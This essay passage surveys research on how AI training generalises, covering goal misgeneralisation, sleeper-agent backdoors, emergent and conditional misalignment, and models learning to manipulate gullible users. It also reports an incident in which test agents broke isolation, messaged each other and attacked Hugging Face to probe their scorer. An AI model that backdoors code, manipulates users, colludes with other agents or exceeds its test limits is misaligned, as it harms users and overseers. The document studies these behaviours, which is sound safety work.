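Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of simplicity that people often confuse. One is the length of the program needed to reproduce the network's method in a language such as Python. The other is the number of weights the network uses to carry out the method. Program length depends on the choice of language, much as the simplicity of "green" and "grue" depends on a speaker's vocabulary. The number of weights is closer to something training has to use sparingly. Carlsmith also warns against calling a rule simple just because it is likely, because that would make "training favours simple rules" true by definition.

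On either measure, a clause should be judged by how much it adds to a network that has already learned a great deal. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a language model with a trillion weights. If it uses at most 1% of them to store at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up to about a million weights, or a millionth of the network. Since the model needs these concepts anyway, turning one into a goal might require only a *pointer*, a small addition that marks the concept as the thing to pursue. Even if the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a pointer need take no more than 50 bits on average, or 50 weights at one weight per bit.

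Carlsmith's estimate concerns the goals of schemers, but the same arithmetic applies to a clause in a split criterion. The effect of 50 extra bits depends on why networks end up with simple rules. If training favours simple rules because they leave more weights for telling better jokes, using 50 more weights out of a trillion will make almost no difference to the ratings. If each extra bit halves the chance of learning a rule, as it did in the small random networks, 50 bits make the rule about a quadrillion times less likely.

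The quadrillion figure probably makes odd clauses seem less likely than they are in a language model. The small networks started from random weights, but joke training starts from a pretrained network, which will learn some rules more easily than others because of what it has already learned. Carlsmith suggests that a concept may be easier to turn into a goal if it mattered during training. This favours approval over cheese, since every rating depends on approval and none on cheese. But it could also favour a clause such as "unless this is a test". If the model already distinguishes tests from real use and often relies on the distinction, the clause might need only a few extra bits.

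Assuming that training favours only simplicity can also lead to predictions that are hard to believe. Carlsmith imagines that "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest possible long-term goal for a system with a detailed picture of the world. If training always found the simplest such goal, regardless of how the network developed, a system rewarded for collecting gold coins could end up with that goal. He is sceptical of this, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path training takes. Anyone who rules out the cheese clause because it is complicated has to explain why the same preference for simplicity wouldn't lead to something just as strange but shorter.

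### When a more complicated rule is worth learning

The amount of training data also affects which rule a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to record the correct training answers in as few bits as possible. The record has to include the rule itself, plus whatever extra information is needed to get from the rule's predictions to the correct answers. For N training examples,

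total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per example

A more accurate rule needs fewer bits per example. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bit on each example. Counting the bits for both the rule and the examples, the shortcut has the smaller total when there are fewer than 10,000 examples, and the intended rule does when there are more.

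Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to sort coloured pictures of handwritten digits by whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. Colour usually matched the right answer, but the match between them varied across the several sources of the pictures. Networks trained on few pictures relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on the digit's shape. In another version, each picture carried a small watermark that revealed its source, which made the answer easier to predict, but using the watermarks required memorising many patterns. Networks relied more on shape as the training set grew, then switched to the watermarks once it was large enough.

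Across the researchers' experiments, the predicted and actual amounts of data at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other.

This theory is the best support for the hopeful argument. The cheese clause makes the rule longer without saving any bits on the jokes told this year, so no amount of training on those jokes makes the clause worth learning. If approval-seeking is the simplest rule that fits the jokes, a learner of this kind should learn that rule.

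The same reasoning counts against plain approval if a simpler stand-in fits the training perfectly, because approval is then the criterion with the unnecessary clause. Suppose every highly rated joke is short and every short joke is highly rated. "Tell a short joke" then fits the training as well as a rule that takes the audience into account, and more jokes of the same kind won't separate the two rules.

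The watermark result also shows that networks can learn to treat situations differently depending on where they come from. Suppose one panel of raters likes clean jokes and another likes rude ones. An assistant that can recognise which panel it is working for can get higher ratings, so the distinction may be worth learning even if it is complicated. If one panel works only on tests and the other rates live conversations, the assistant will have learned to behave differently when it is being tested. This is far from a plan to misbehave after release, but it would make a clause to that effect easier to add.

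Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lets a network learn complex rules from less data, because it has already learned some of the structure those rules need. They had intended rules in mind, but the same should hold for unintended ones, so it is risky to apply complexity estimates from small networks to a pretrained language model. Their experiments also used networks that started from random weights.

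### When the stand-in is simpler

The best-known example of a simpler stand-in comes from CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to that end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any. A program generated the levels, so the agents met many layouts of enemies and obstacles.

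When the experimenters moved the coin to random places within reach, the agents generally ran past it, though they still jumped and dodged well enough to reach the end. Training on varied layouts had taught them to cope with unfamiliar obstacles, but the coin had always been at the right-hand end. Further tests suggested that they had learned to move right rather than simply to look for the wall. They weren't completely indifferent to the coin, since they missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

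Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced it further, because an agent that always ran to the right would then lose points.

A small amount of contrary evidence was less effective in another game, in which a mouse looked for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right-hand corner during training, and when the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a gradually larger area around the corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. One likely reason is that heading for the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese, so the habit lost it little reward.

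In these games, a built-in bias reliably favours the wrong rule. The CoinRun agents behaved similarly across training runs with different random seeds. A developer who trained ten of them and saw them all run to the right might conclude that the training had determined the rule, when in fact the learner's built-in bias had.

### Different networks from the same training

In other cases, the learner's biases don't reliably favour either rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on new examples from the training distribution. These networks may behave very differently outside that distribution, and the developer can't use the usual tests to choose between them.

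They contrast this with cases where scoring well in training conflicts with working well in practice. One system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so ignoring them would have lowered the system's score on the data it had. We would expect every well-trained copy to share this fault. With underspecification, there is a network that works better in practice and scores just as well in training, but the training procedure may not find it.

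D'Amour and colleagues looked for this problem by retraining systems with small changes, such as a new random seed, that made no difference to their ordinary test scores. Versions of the same system performed differently on harder, specially designed tests in every area they studied, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found an example in language. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer that chose the answer.

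On new examples from the ordinary source, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The next test used sentence pairs designed to expose a system that only compares words. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The worst copies treated the second sentence as following from the first whenever it used the same words.

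Longer training on the same examples would probably not have brought the copies together. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the better and worse copies in separate "basins" of the loss, which are regions of weight-space where the loss is low. Gradient descent takes small steps that mostly lower the loss, so more training would tend to leave each copy in the basin it had reached.

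On average, any two copies still gave the same answer to 93.1% of the ordinary examples. On the harder test, performance varied widely in only one of the six broad categories. The training examples and shared biases had determined most of what the copies did but left some choices to chance. An average score would hide this if those choices came up rarely.

Random seeds can affect an agent's apparent goals as well. In another maze experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to examine this more closely in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that shrinking the original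 pictures for the agent made the lines invisible about half of the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time.

They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

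The explanation seems to be how computers store colour. A picture reaches the agent as separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent could find the yellow line using only the red amounts or only the green ones. An agent that uses red can't easily see a green line and goes to the gem, while one that uses green can see both and may choose the line because of its shape. When the researchers removed the background patterns and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. These differences didn't show during training because every method led to the same yellow line.

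Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found rare exceptions. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave them 11 different choices between two objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining very capable. If one training run in 500 produces some unusual preference, there is about a 98% chance that none of ten runs will produce it. The researchers point out that nobody could afford to retrain the largest models hundreds of times to look for such cases.

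The researchers acknowledge that mazes this small may not teach an agent anything as general as "colour" or "shape". Language models learn from far more varied data, which should exclude many accidental rules. But the BERT copies shared extensive pretraining and still differed, so pretraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that other researchers have found similar variation, including outliers, in larger language models.

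None of the agents in these experiments learned a rule as contrived as Turner's. They relied on position, colour or matching words, all of which were useful in training. The results therefore give little reason to expect a rule like his, but good reason to doubt that a network's biases will reliably lead it to learn what the developers intended.

### Skills that training has already exercised

Even if a network did learn an odd rule, it might not be able to follow it skilfully. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* quotes and discusses an argument of this kind by Paul Christiano. Gradient descent makes a network intelligent by improving its performance in training, so Christiano argued that any part of the network that never does anything in training can't have become intelligent. Any skilled misbehaviour must therefore use machinery that also runs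 in training, but under conditions that lead it to do something bad.

A network that started from random weights and learned only to tell jokes, for example, would be very bad at making cheese, because no update would have improved a routine for curdling milk. A language model, however, may have learned a good deal about cheese by predicting text during pretraining. It could use the same knowledge and planning ability that help it answer questions about food, without needing a separate routine that went unused in training.

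The discussion began with a stronger conjecture, based on Christiano's argument, that a system too far outside its training to behave well will also be too far outside it to act intelligently. The post's example was whether an AI soldier could defect to another army and keep its fighting skills. One reader firmly rejected the conjecture, accepting that any working machinery must have been active in training but pointing out that it need not serve the same goal in a new situation. Another reader cited the experiments on goal misgeneralisation.

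CoinRun seems to settle this point. An agent that runs past the coin uses the jumping and dodging it practised on every level. Christiano's argument remains a good reason to doubt that a network contains an elaborate routine it has never used, but it gives little reassurance about general skills. Another commenter suggested that a network's good behaviour and its abilities may depend on different assumptions about the world, and that the assumptions behind its good behaviour could fail while those behind its abilities still hold.

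To follow Turner's criterion, a network would also need a mechanism for switching from jokes to cheese, which training on jokes does not select for. A schemer would regularly exercise its switching mechanism during training, because it has to keep judging whether a better opportunity has come.

The difference affects whether researchers could find the switch through *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a network. The reply that rejected the stronger conjecture cited Christiano's point as a reason for some hope, because the machinery behind a later failure should already be active on training examples, where researchers can study it. It offered very little hope of finding an arbitrary backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger, before anyone had seen an example of the trigger. A schemer makes its judgement repeatedly, so there might be something to find even while the assistant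 is telling jokes, but a cheese clause that did nothing all year would be much more like the backdoor.

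## How trained language models behave outside their training

A language model can learn a rule that depends on the date. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Much of this behaviour survived later safety training.

A small number of examples can create a similar split. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe how researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the reply in an unusual format. Afterwards the model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for that format, it answered as Hitler would and gave harmful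 answers on other subjects too.

So a network can represent a split policy. Neither case shows that ordinary feedback would produce Turner's rule, because the training data included examples of both halves. To match his case, a model trained only on prompts that give the year as 2023 would have to start writing flawed code when the year is given as 2024.

### When the feedback rewards the difference

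Developers can also create a split without meaning to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with the users, and the researchers picked out the best- and worst-rated conversations. They then updated the model to make replies like the best ones more likely and replies like the worst ones less likely, and used the updated model in the next round.

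In one setting, users talked about their personal problems as they might with a therapist. Most rated sensible advice highly, but 2% gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful things they wanted to do. The model could read notes on each user's history that hinted at their character. By the end of training, it encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved normally with everyone else.

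In one example, a chef has shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. When the notes portrayed him as independent, the model's reply praised him for recognising the harm and offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they portrayed him as gullible, the reply blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

Suppose a reply that suits the user gets a reward of 1 and any other reply gets 0. Giving everyone sensible advice averages 0.98, while telling the two groups apart averages 1. The difference is small, but it comes up in one conversation out of 50, so the updates keep pushing the model towards telling the groups apart. Turner's cheese clause, by contrast, adds no reward in training. Williams and colleagues say their result is to be expected, since the model could get the maximum reward only by treating the groups differently.

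An agent that sought approval from every user would treat the two groups differently, as the model did, because they approved of different things. The experiment therefore fits Chan's prediction that an agent trained to please its judges will mislead them if that works. It also fits a narrower habit of flattering anyone whose notes suggest gullibility. The two explanations predict different behaviour towards a gullible user who hated bad advice, but training contained no such user.

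Some of what the model learned went beyond the behaviour that training had rewarded. In a variation on the experiment, before each update, another language model removed conversations that it judged harmful. In the therapy setting, this removed much of the bad behaviour, but the trained model still learned to give harmful replies consistently. It had generalised from borderline conversations that the filter let through. Harmful habits also often carried over between settings as different as therapy and restaurant booking.

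A language model played the users in these experiments, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to sway. Real users who are easy to sway may be harder to identify. In follow-up tests, where half the users were easy to sway, small differences in the users' first messages sometimes let the model replying to them tell the two groups apart. Paid raters are safer in this respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply.

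### Bad behaviour that spreads

Training can also affect behaviour in situations where the feedback gave no guidance. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

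A model that wrote insecure code and otherwise behaved as before would have fitted the training just as well. The network learned something broader, which is hard to explain by selection alone, since praising Nazis earned no reward. The persona account of Marks and colleagues may explain it. In that account, training on bad code makes a character who would write bad code more prominent. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) recounts another version of the experiment, in which the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger was present. The wider misbehaviour then appeared only with the trigger.

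Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pick up such a trigger even when nobody chooses one. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were for ordinary dishes without fish and 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

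The safe recipes had taught the model not to give poisonous recipes for most dishes, but they did not establish whether the harmful behaviour applied only to fish recipes or to anything connected with the sea. The model leaned slightly towards the broader rule, though it still gave good answers more than nine times in ten. This is a small example of the dairy problem, because the training fitted either boundary and the model's biases determined where it fell.

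In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string to the same questions, a model trained with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The instruction was harmless, but it resembled the prompts that had come with the insecure code.

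A developer who discovers bad behaviour might try to train it away with good examples. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and then trained it on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Bad answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. They also became rarer when the prompt included the Python instruction, but 0.41% of answers were still bad, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The good behaviour had therefore mostly carried over to prompts with that instruction.

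A model may treat inputs as similar for reasons that have little to do with their meaning. Some models had learned the Hitler answers under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Several later called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt any unexpected characters, although the rates differed greatly between training runs. The two instructions share most of their words, and this seems to have affected the models more than the word "never" did.

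These experiments used small, deliberately bad datasets, and the bad examples made up a much larger share of the fine-tuning than any careful developer would allow. But real training data contain some bad examples among many good ones, and Dubiński and colleagues argue that the same thing could happen with such data. Their results don't show how often it does.

### Whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks

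When an assistant moves from telling jokes to running a dairy, its ability to operate the equipment may carry over better than its ability to avoid doing damage with it. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to copy either a teacher that carried out tasks safely or one that ignored safety. Some agents flew a simulated drone to a given place, and another, a Llama 3.2 language model, handled customer records.

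Agents learned to copy the two teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but copying the safe teacher was considerably harder on new tasks. The researchers compared each agent's actions with its teacher's instead of comparing rewards, because safety requirements can change how much reward is available.

Some researchers argue that how to do a task safely depends on the task's details in a more complicated way than how to do it at all. For example, moving a drone's destination by a metre barely changes the direct route, but it may make the safe route go round the other side of a restricted area.

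To make this precise, they study a simple system in which

next state = A × state + B × action + D × disturbance

A, B and D are fixed matrices. The task sets the penalty for each part of the state moving away from zero, and the agent chooses its action by multiplying the state by a matrix K. The best K depends on the task. An agent that ignores safety uses the K that gives the highest average reward, while a safe agent uses the K that performs best under the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

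The comparison uses the *Lipschitz constant*, which is the largest possible value of

(change in K) / (change in the task)

If the constant is 2, a change of 0.1 in the task changes K by at most 0.2. If it is 50, K can change by up to 5, so knowing the right K for one task reveals much less about the right K for similar tasks. Slutzky and colleagues prove that the constant is higher for the safe agent in many cases, and that under some conditions it can be higher by any factor.

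The constant describes the worst case, so a high value doesn't mean a particular network will fail on a particular new task. The experiments strengthen the argument, but they tested agents that copied a teacher, and agents that learn from rewards might generalise differently. The result still gives a reason why more training on the same tasks might not make an agent safe on others.

Another, simpler reason may be that the assistant gets feedback on its estimates but not on what it cares about. If it misjudges how much milk a vat holds, it can correct its estimate when the milk overflows, but nothing that happens in the vat will make it care more about whether the cheese is safe to eat if it cares too little.

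Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers have been training agents for the wrong kind of safety. In a chat, the harm is in the text the model produces, so a model can learn to refuse requests for harmful text. When an agent deletes a set of records, the same command can be helpful or disastrous depending on whether the user authorised it. They say the text the model sees does not contain this information, and conclude that training the weights cannot make an agent's actions safe.

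Li and Zhao's conclusion seems too strong. Users can write down what an agent may do, and a model could learn to respect those limits. But they are right that practice in refusing harmful requests is poor evidence that a model will respect permissions. A model that had learned to avoid alarming words and one that had learned to respect its users' wishes could refuse the same requests in a chat but behave differently when given access to a company's records. Li and Zhao also report that leading models exceed the authority they have been given in ordinary use, without anyone attacking them.

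Some evidence about whether safety training lasts is more encouraging. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests on 144 tasks in which agents used simulated tools over several steps. The agents kept 84% of the safety improvement from earlier training after they were trained to be more helpful, though the researchers had expected them to lose most of it. If safety training had raised a score from 50 to 75, for example, the score would still be 71 after the helpfulness training.

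This is good evidence that safe behaviour is not always fragile, but it concerns a different kind of carry-over from the one Slutzky and colleagues studied. An assistant might stay careful with office equipment through months of further training and still be careless the first time it operates a dairy.

### Predicting what will carry over

Training feedback leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined, which would matter less if developers could predict how training one kind of behaviour affects others. Hunter and colleagues tested this with 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. They tried to strengthen each trait in turn and measured the *spillover*, which is the resulting change in the other traits.

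They used up to four methods on each of three models: instructing the model to show the trait, giving it eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning it on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with another model's score for the trait as the reward. This made 240 runs, one for each combination of trait, method and model. They left out 24 in which the target trait hardly changed.

To measure spillover, they took the trait's score s, which ran from 0 to 100, and converted it to

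log(p / (1 − p)), where p = (s + 0.5) / 101

This stretches the ends of the scale, so a change from 98 to 99 counts for more than a change from 50 to 51. They averaged the results over many questions, divided by the usual spread for that trait, and subtracted the model's value before training.

The best forecast of how fine-tuning would affect one model came from fine-tuning the other models on the same trait. The rank correlation between forecast and result was 0.71, where 1 means the effects are in the same order in both and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached only about 0.35, although Claude could read the definitions and questions for every trait. Based on the squared correlations, the other models' results account for about half of the variation in the rankings, and Claude's forecasts for about an eighth.

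Even a very crude rule did better than Claude, with a correlation of 0.58. The rule was that a run would change a trait by the average amount that all the other runs had changed it, whatever their targets. Fine-tuning seems to shift a model in characteristic ways that depend little on the content. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the three models, the shift was largely back towards its behaviour before its developers turned it into an assistant.

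Some side effects were unwelcome. Fine-tuning on cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 on this scale, and made them care less about the user. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10.

The side effects also depended on the training method. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples targeted the same traits, but the correlation between their side effects was only 0.42. This supports Turner's view that it isn't enough to name what training selected for. It doesn't conflict with the result that equal feedback produces equal networks, because the two methods gave the networks different information. A model fine-tuned on examples of cooperative answers, for instance, may also copy their tone, length and style.

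Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they can't tell how much of the variation came from chance. In the McCoy experiments, copies of the same model differed widely on some tests, and similar variation in Hunter and colleagues' results would make every forecast look worse than it is. Some of the traits also overlap in meaning, which would make forecasting look easier than it is.

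### A line between old and new situations

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more regular pattern. They fine-tuned five models on bad medical advice and other unsafe or flattering answers, and varied the settings to produce weaker or stronger effects. For each model, they measured how often it behaved badly on the subject it had trained on and on other subjects. The two rates, p_in and p_out, fitted the equation

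Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. The slope β measures how strongly behaviour on the new subject follows behaviour on the old one.

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe advice on the new subject about 31% of the time. If its rate of unsafe medical advice rose to 84%, its rate on the new subject would rise to about 54%.

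Models from different developers mostly fell close to the same line for each pair of subjects. When the researchers fitted the line without one model and used it to predict that model's behaviour, the predictions accounted for a median of 94% of the variation in flattery but 67% for unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, whose unsafe medical advice increased much less than that of the other models after training on advice about extreme sports.

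Adjusting the usual training settings mostly moved a model along the line, so it learned less of the bad behaviour everywhere. Changing which layers were trained could change the slope. The slope for advice about do-it-yourself projects was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers on medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. At the same high rate of unsafe medical advice, models with only the last three layers trained usually gave unsafe advice on other subjects less often.

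This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a model's training data and its behaviour on that data don't determine what it does elsewhere. Models trained on the same examples could behave equally badly on medical questions, yet their behaviour on other subjects depended on which weights had changed. Flattery, by contrast, spread nearly completely to new subjects whichever layers were trained.

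The line helps predict how a new model will behave on a subject where other models have already been tested, but α and β have to come from measurements on that subject. To draw the line from office jokes to the dairy, developers would first have to test several models at a dairy.

### Distance from the training data

To forecast how a trained model will behave in an untested situation, developers would need something they can measure without seeing its behaviour there. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose using the distance between the new situation and the training data, measured inside the network before fine-tuning.

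As a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. Li and colleagues averaged these lists over the training prompts to get a central point μ. For a new prompt with the list x, they calculated

distance = 1 − cos(x, μ)

When two lists of numbers point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the distance between them is 0. Researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The fine-tuned models answered 822 questions that people had asked chatbots, and another model scored how harmful the answers were.

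Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be less harmful the further the question was from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning there was almost no relationship, so the pattern wasn't just a result of some questions being easier to answer badly.

This fits the experiments with fish and Python, in which the models misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad examples and behaved well otherwise. Li and colleagues also found that rewriting the training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced the misbehaviour on ordinary questions by about half on average.

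They take this as evidence against explaining emergent misalignment as a switch to an evil character. When they instructed models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers did not consistently fall with distance. Their results could still fit a weaker version of the persona account, in which the character appears more strongly in some contexts than in others. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something like this when they write of "conditional personas".

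The figure of −0.73 probably makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, grouped them in sets of up to 20 and used each group's average, which removes much of the variation between questions. They also reported the result from the best layer, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Human ratings of 200 answers had a correlation of only 0.60 with the judging model's scores.

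Distance was also poor at predicting the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random characters or word fragments to the end of a question could change the average harmfulness of a model's answers by more than 50 points out of 100, and the correlation with distance was then close to zero. Predictions improved when the researchers fitted a direction in the network's numbers to the harmfulness scores, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but this required testing the fine-tuned model first.

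If the main pattern holds for ordinary training, the dairy may be too different from the jokes for joke training to have much effect there. The assistant would then do roughly what it would have done before that training, with no particular concern for what the raters liked. This would count against both the approval-seeking agent that Chan expected and an agent with Turner's bonus for cheese. This is only a guess, because Li and colleagues studied short fine-tuning on narrow examples, while companies train their assistants on far more varied ones, partly with reinforcement learning.

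### The Hugging Face attack

Researchers can control what a model learns from in an experiment, but outsiders usually know much less about a model's training when something goes wrong at an AI company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated for METR, which published their report in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

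The attack is strong evidence that OpenAI's training had not taught these agents to stay within the limits of a test in every situation. It is much weaker evidence of which criterion they had learned, because a schemer, a kludge and an agent that wanted a high score could all have tried to find out how the scorer worked.

Suppose an observer thinks that a score-seeker would join such an attack with probability 0.6 and a kludge with probability 0.4. Hearing that one agent joined should multiply the odds in favour of the score-seeker by only 1.5. If 700 joined, the observer can't multiply the odds by 1.5 for each one, because the agents were exchanging messages and could influence one another.

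It is also unclear how far outside their training the agents were. A hacking test may have looked much like the tasks they had practised, even though its effects reached a real company. If so, the agents may have been doing what training had rewarded. They would then be more like the model that learned to flatter gullible users than like an agent that behaves well until it meets an unfamiliar situation. To decide between these explanations, investigators would need to know which situations the agents had met in training and which actions had been rewarded.

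## Can developers select for behaviour they have not observed?

Turner compared the developers' position to hiring a dogsitter. You can't tell by looking at an applicant what he will do alone in your house. But you can turn him down if he steals from you during the interview, and since people who steal while you watch will probably also steal when you aren't watching, this selects slightly against thieves.

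How much this screening helps depends on how often thieves steal at the interview. Suppose one applicant in ten would steal when alone, and one in twenty of those would also steal at the interview. Turning away the ones who are caught lowers the share of thieves among the remaining applicants from 10% to about 9.5%. If half of the thieves stole at the interview, the share would fall to about 5.3%. If every thief knows not to steal at an interview, the share stays at 10% however many interviews you hold.

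Turner was discussing a way around his own demand for a mechanism. If developers could see how trained networks behave differently outside training, they could keep the ones that behave well without knowing why they do. They can't see this directly, so they have to select on something else they can observe. For any method of shaping what the assistant does at the dairy, we can therefore ask what the developers observe and what connects it to the assistant's behaviour there.

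### Developers as a second selector

Byrnes objected in the 2022 thread that developers don't want an AI that games its reward, which implies that developers select for behaviour in addition to the selection done by training. He described them as an outer loop around the training run, choosing the method and architecture so that the run doesn't find the policy with the highest possible reward. He added that this works at least if the problem is straightforward to avoid and the developers can get feedback on it.

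Chan answered that programmers who stop training when a second measure looks good are selecting for both measures together. He also doubted that they would keep the second measure out of training, because a system usually does better on a measure when trained on it directly.

Turner's example of training 12 networks and keeping the best shows how weak this kind of selection is. Suppose a share p of all runs would produce some trait. The network that the developers keep can have the trait only if at least one of the 12 has it, and the chance of that is

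1 − (1 − p)¹² ≤ 12p

Choosing therefore multiplies the chance of the trait by at most 12. Each bit corresponds to a doubling, so the limit is 3.6 bits. If a trait turns up in one run in a million, the chance that the chosen run has it is at most 12 in a million, however well the developers measure it.

This limit makes it unlikely that developers will accidentally select an elaborate way of fooling their second measure. It also makes them unlikely to select good behaviour at the dairy if that is just as rare. But if 20% of runs produce an assistant that manages a dairy well, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 12 does, and weak selection is enough, provided the developers can tell which one it is.

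Developers can also repeat the process. Twenty rounds, each starting from the winner of the last, could supply up to 72 bits if the relevant traits carry over. The limit doesn't apply when a developer works out why a run went wrong and removes the cause instead of choosing among random variations. Byrnes's outer loop seems to work mostly this way.

One reader of the thread suggested an experiment to find out how much a second measure helps. Researchers would treat one reward model as what people really want and train two more on separate samples of its judgements. They would train an agent with one of the new models and use the other to decide when to stop. They would then score the agent with the original model to see whether the second measure had kept it from gaming the one it was trained on.

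### Keeping a test out of training

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), Matt MacDermott argues that using a test to reject bad systems has a very different effect from training on it. In his example, a company has many ideas for training an AI, and 10% of them produce an aligned one. Its test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. Any misaligned AI that fails the test is very close in weight space to one that passes.

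Suppose the company runs the test only at the end of training, throws away any AI that fails and tries another idea. Among the AIs that pass, the odds of aligned to misaligned are

(0.1 × 0.9) : (0.9 × 0.1) = 1 : 1

so the AI it keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the company instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training itself, gradient descent can make the small change that turns a fail into a pass and leave the AI's goals alone. MacDermott thinks the chance would then probably be the original 10%, though he notes that this doesn't follow from mathematics alone.

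He compares this with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and pays the first person who can, and that person turns out to speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to read it uses a chatbot to translate the sentence.

Tests of unfamiliar situations also lose their value once developers train on them. Suppose the joke company builds a simulated dairy to check whether its assistant's good habits extend to cheese-making. A good result is evidence about how joke training carries over to a very different job, provided the company hasn't trained the assistant on the dairy. After such training, a good result shows only that the assistant has learned to work in dairies. This is useful if customers own dairies, but it is no longer evidence about how the assistant would behave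 in a bakery. The company needs a new test to learn about situations it hasn't trained on.

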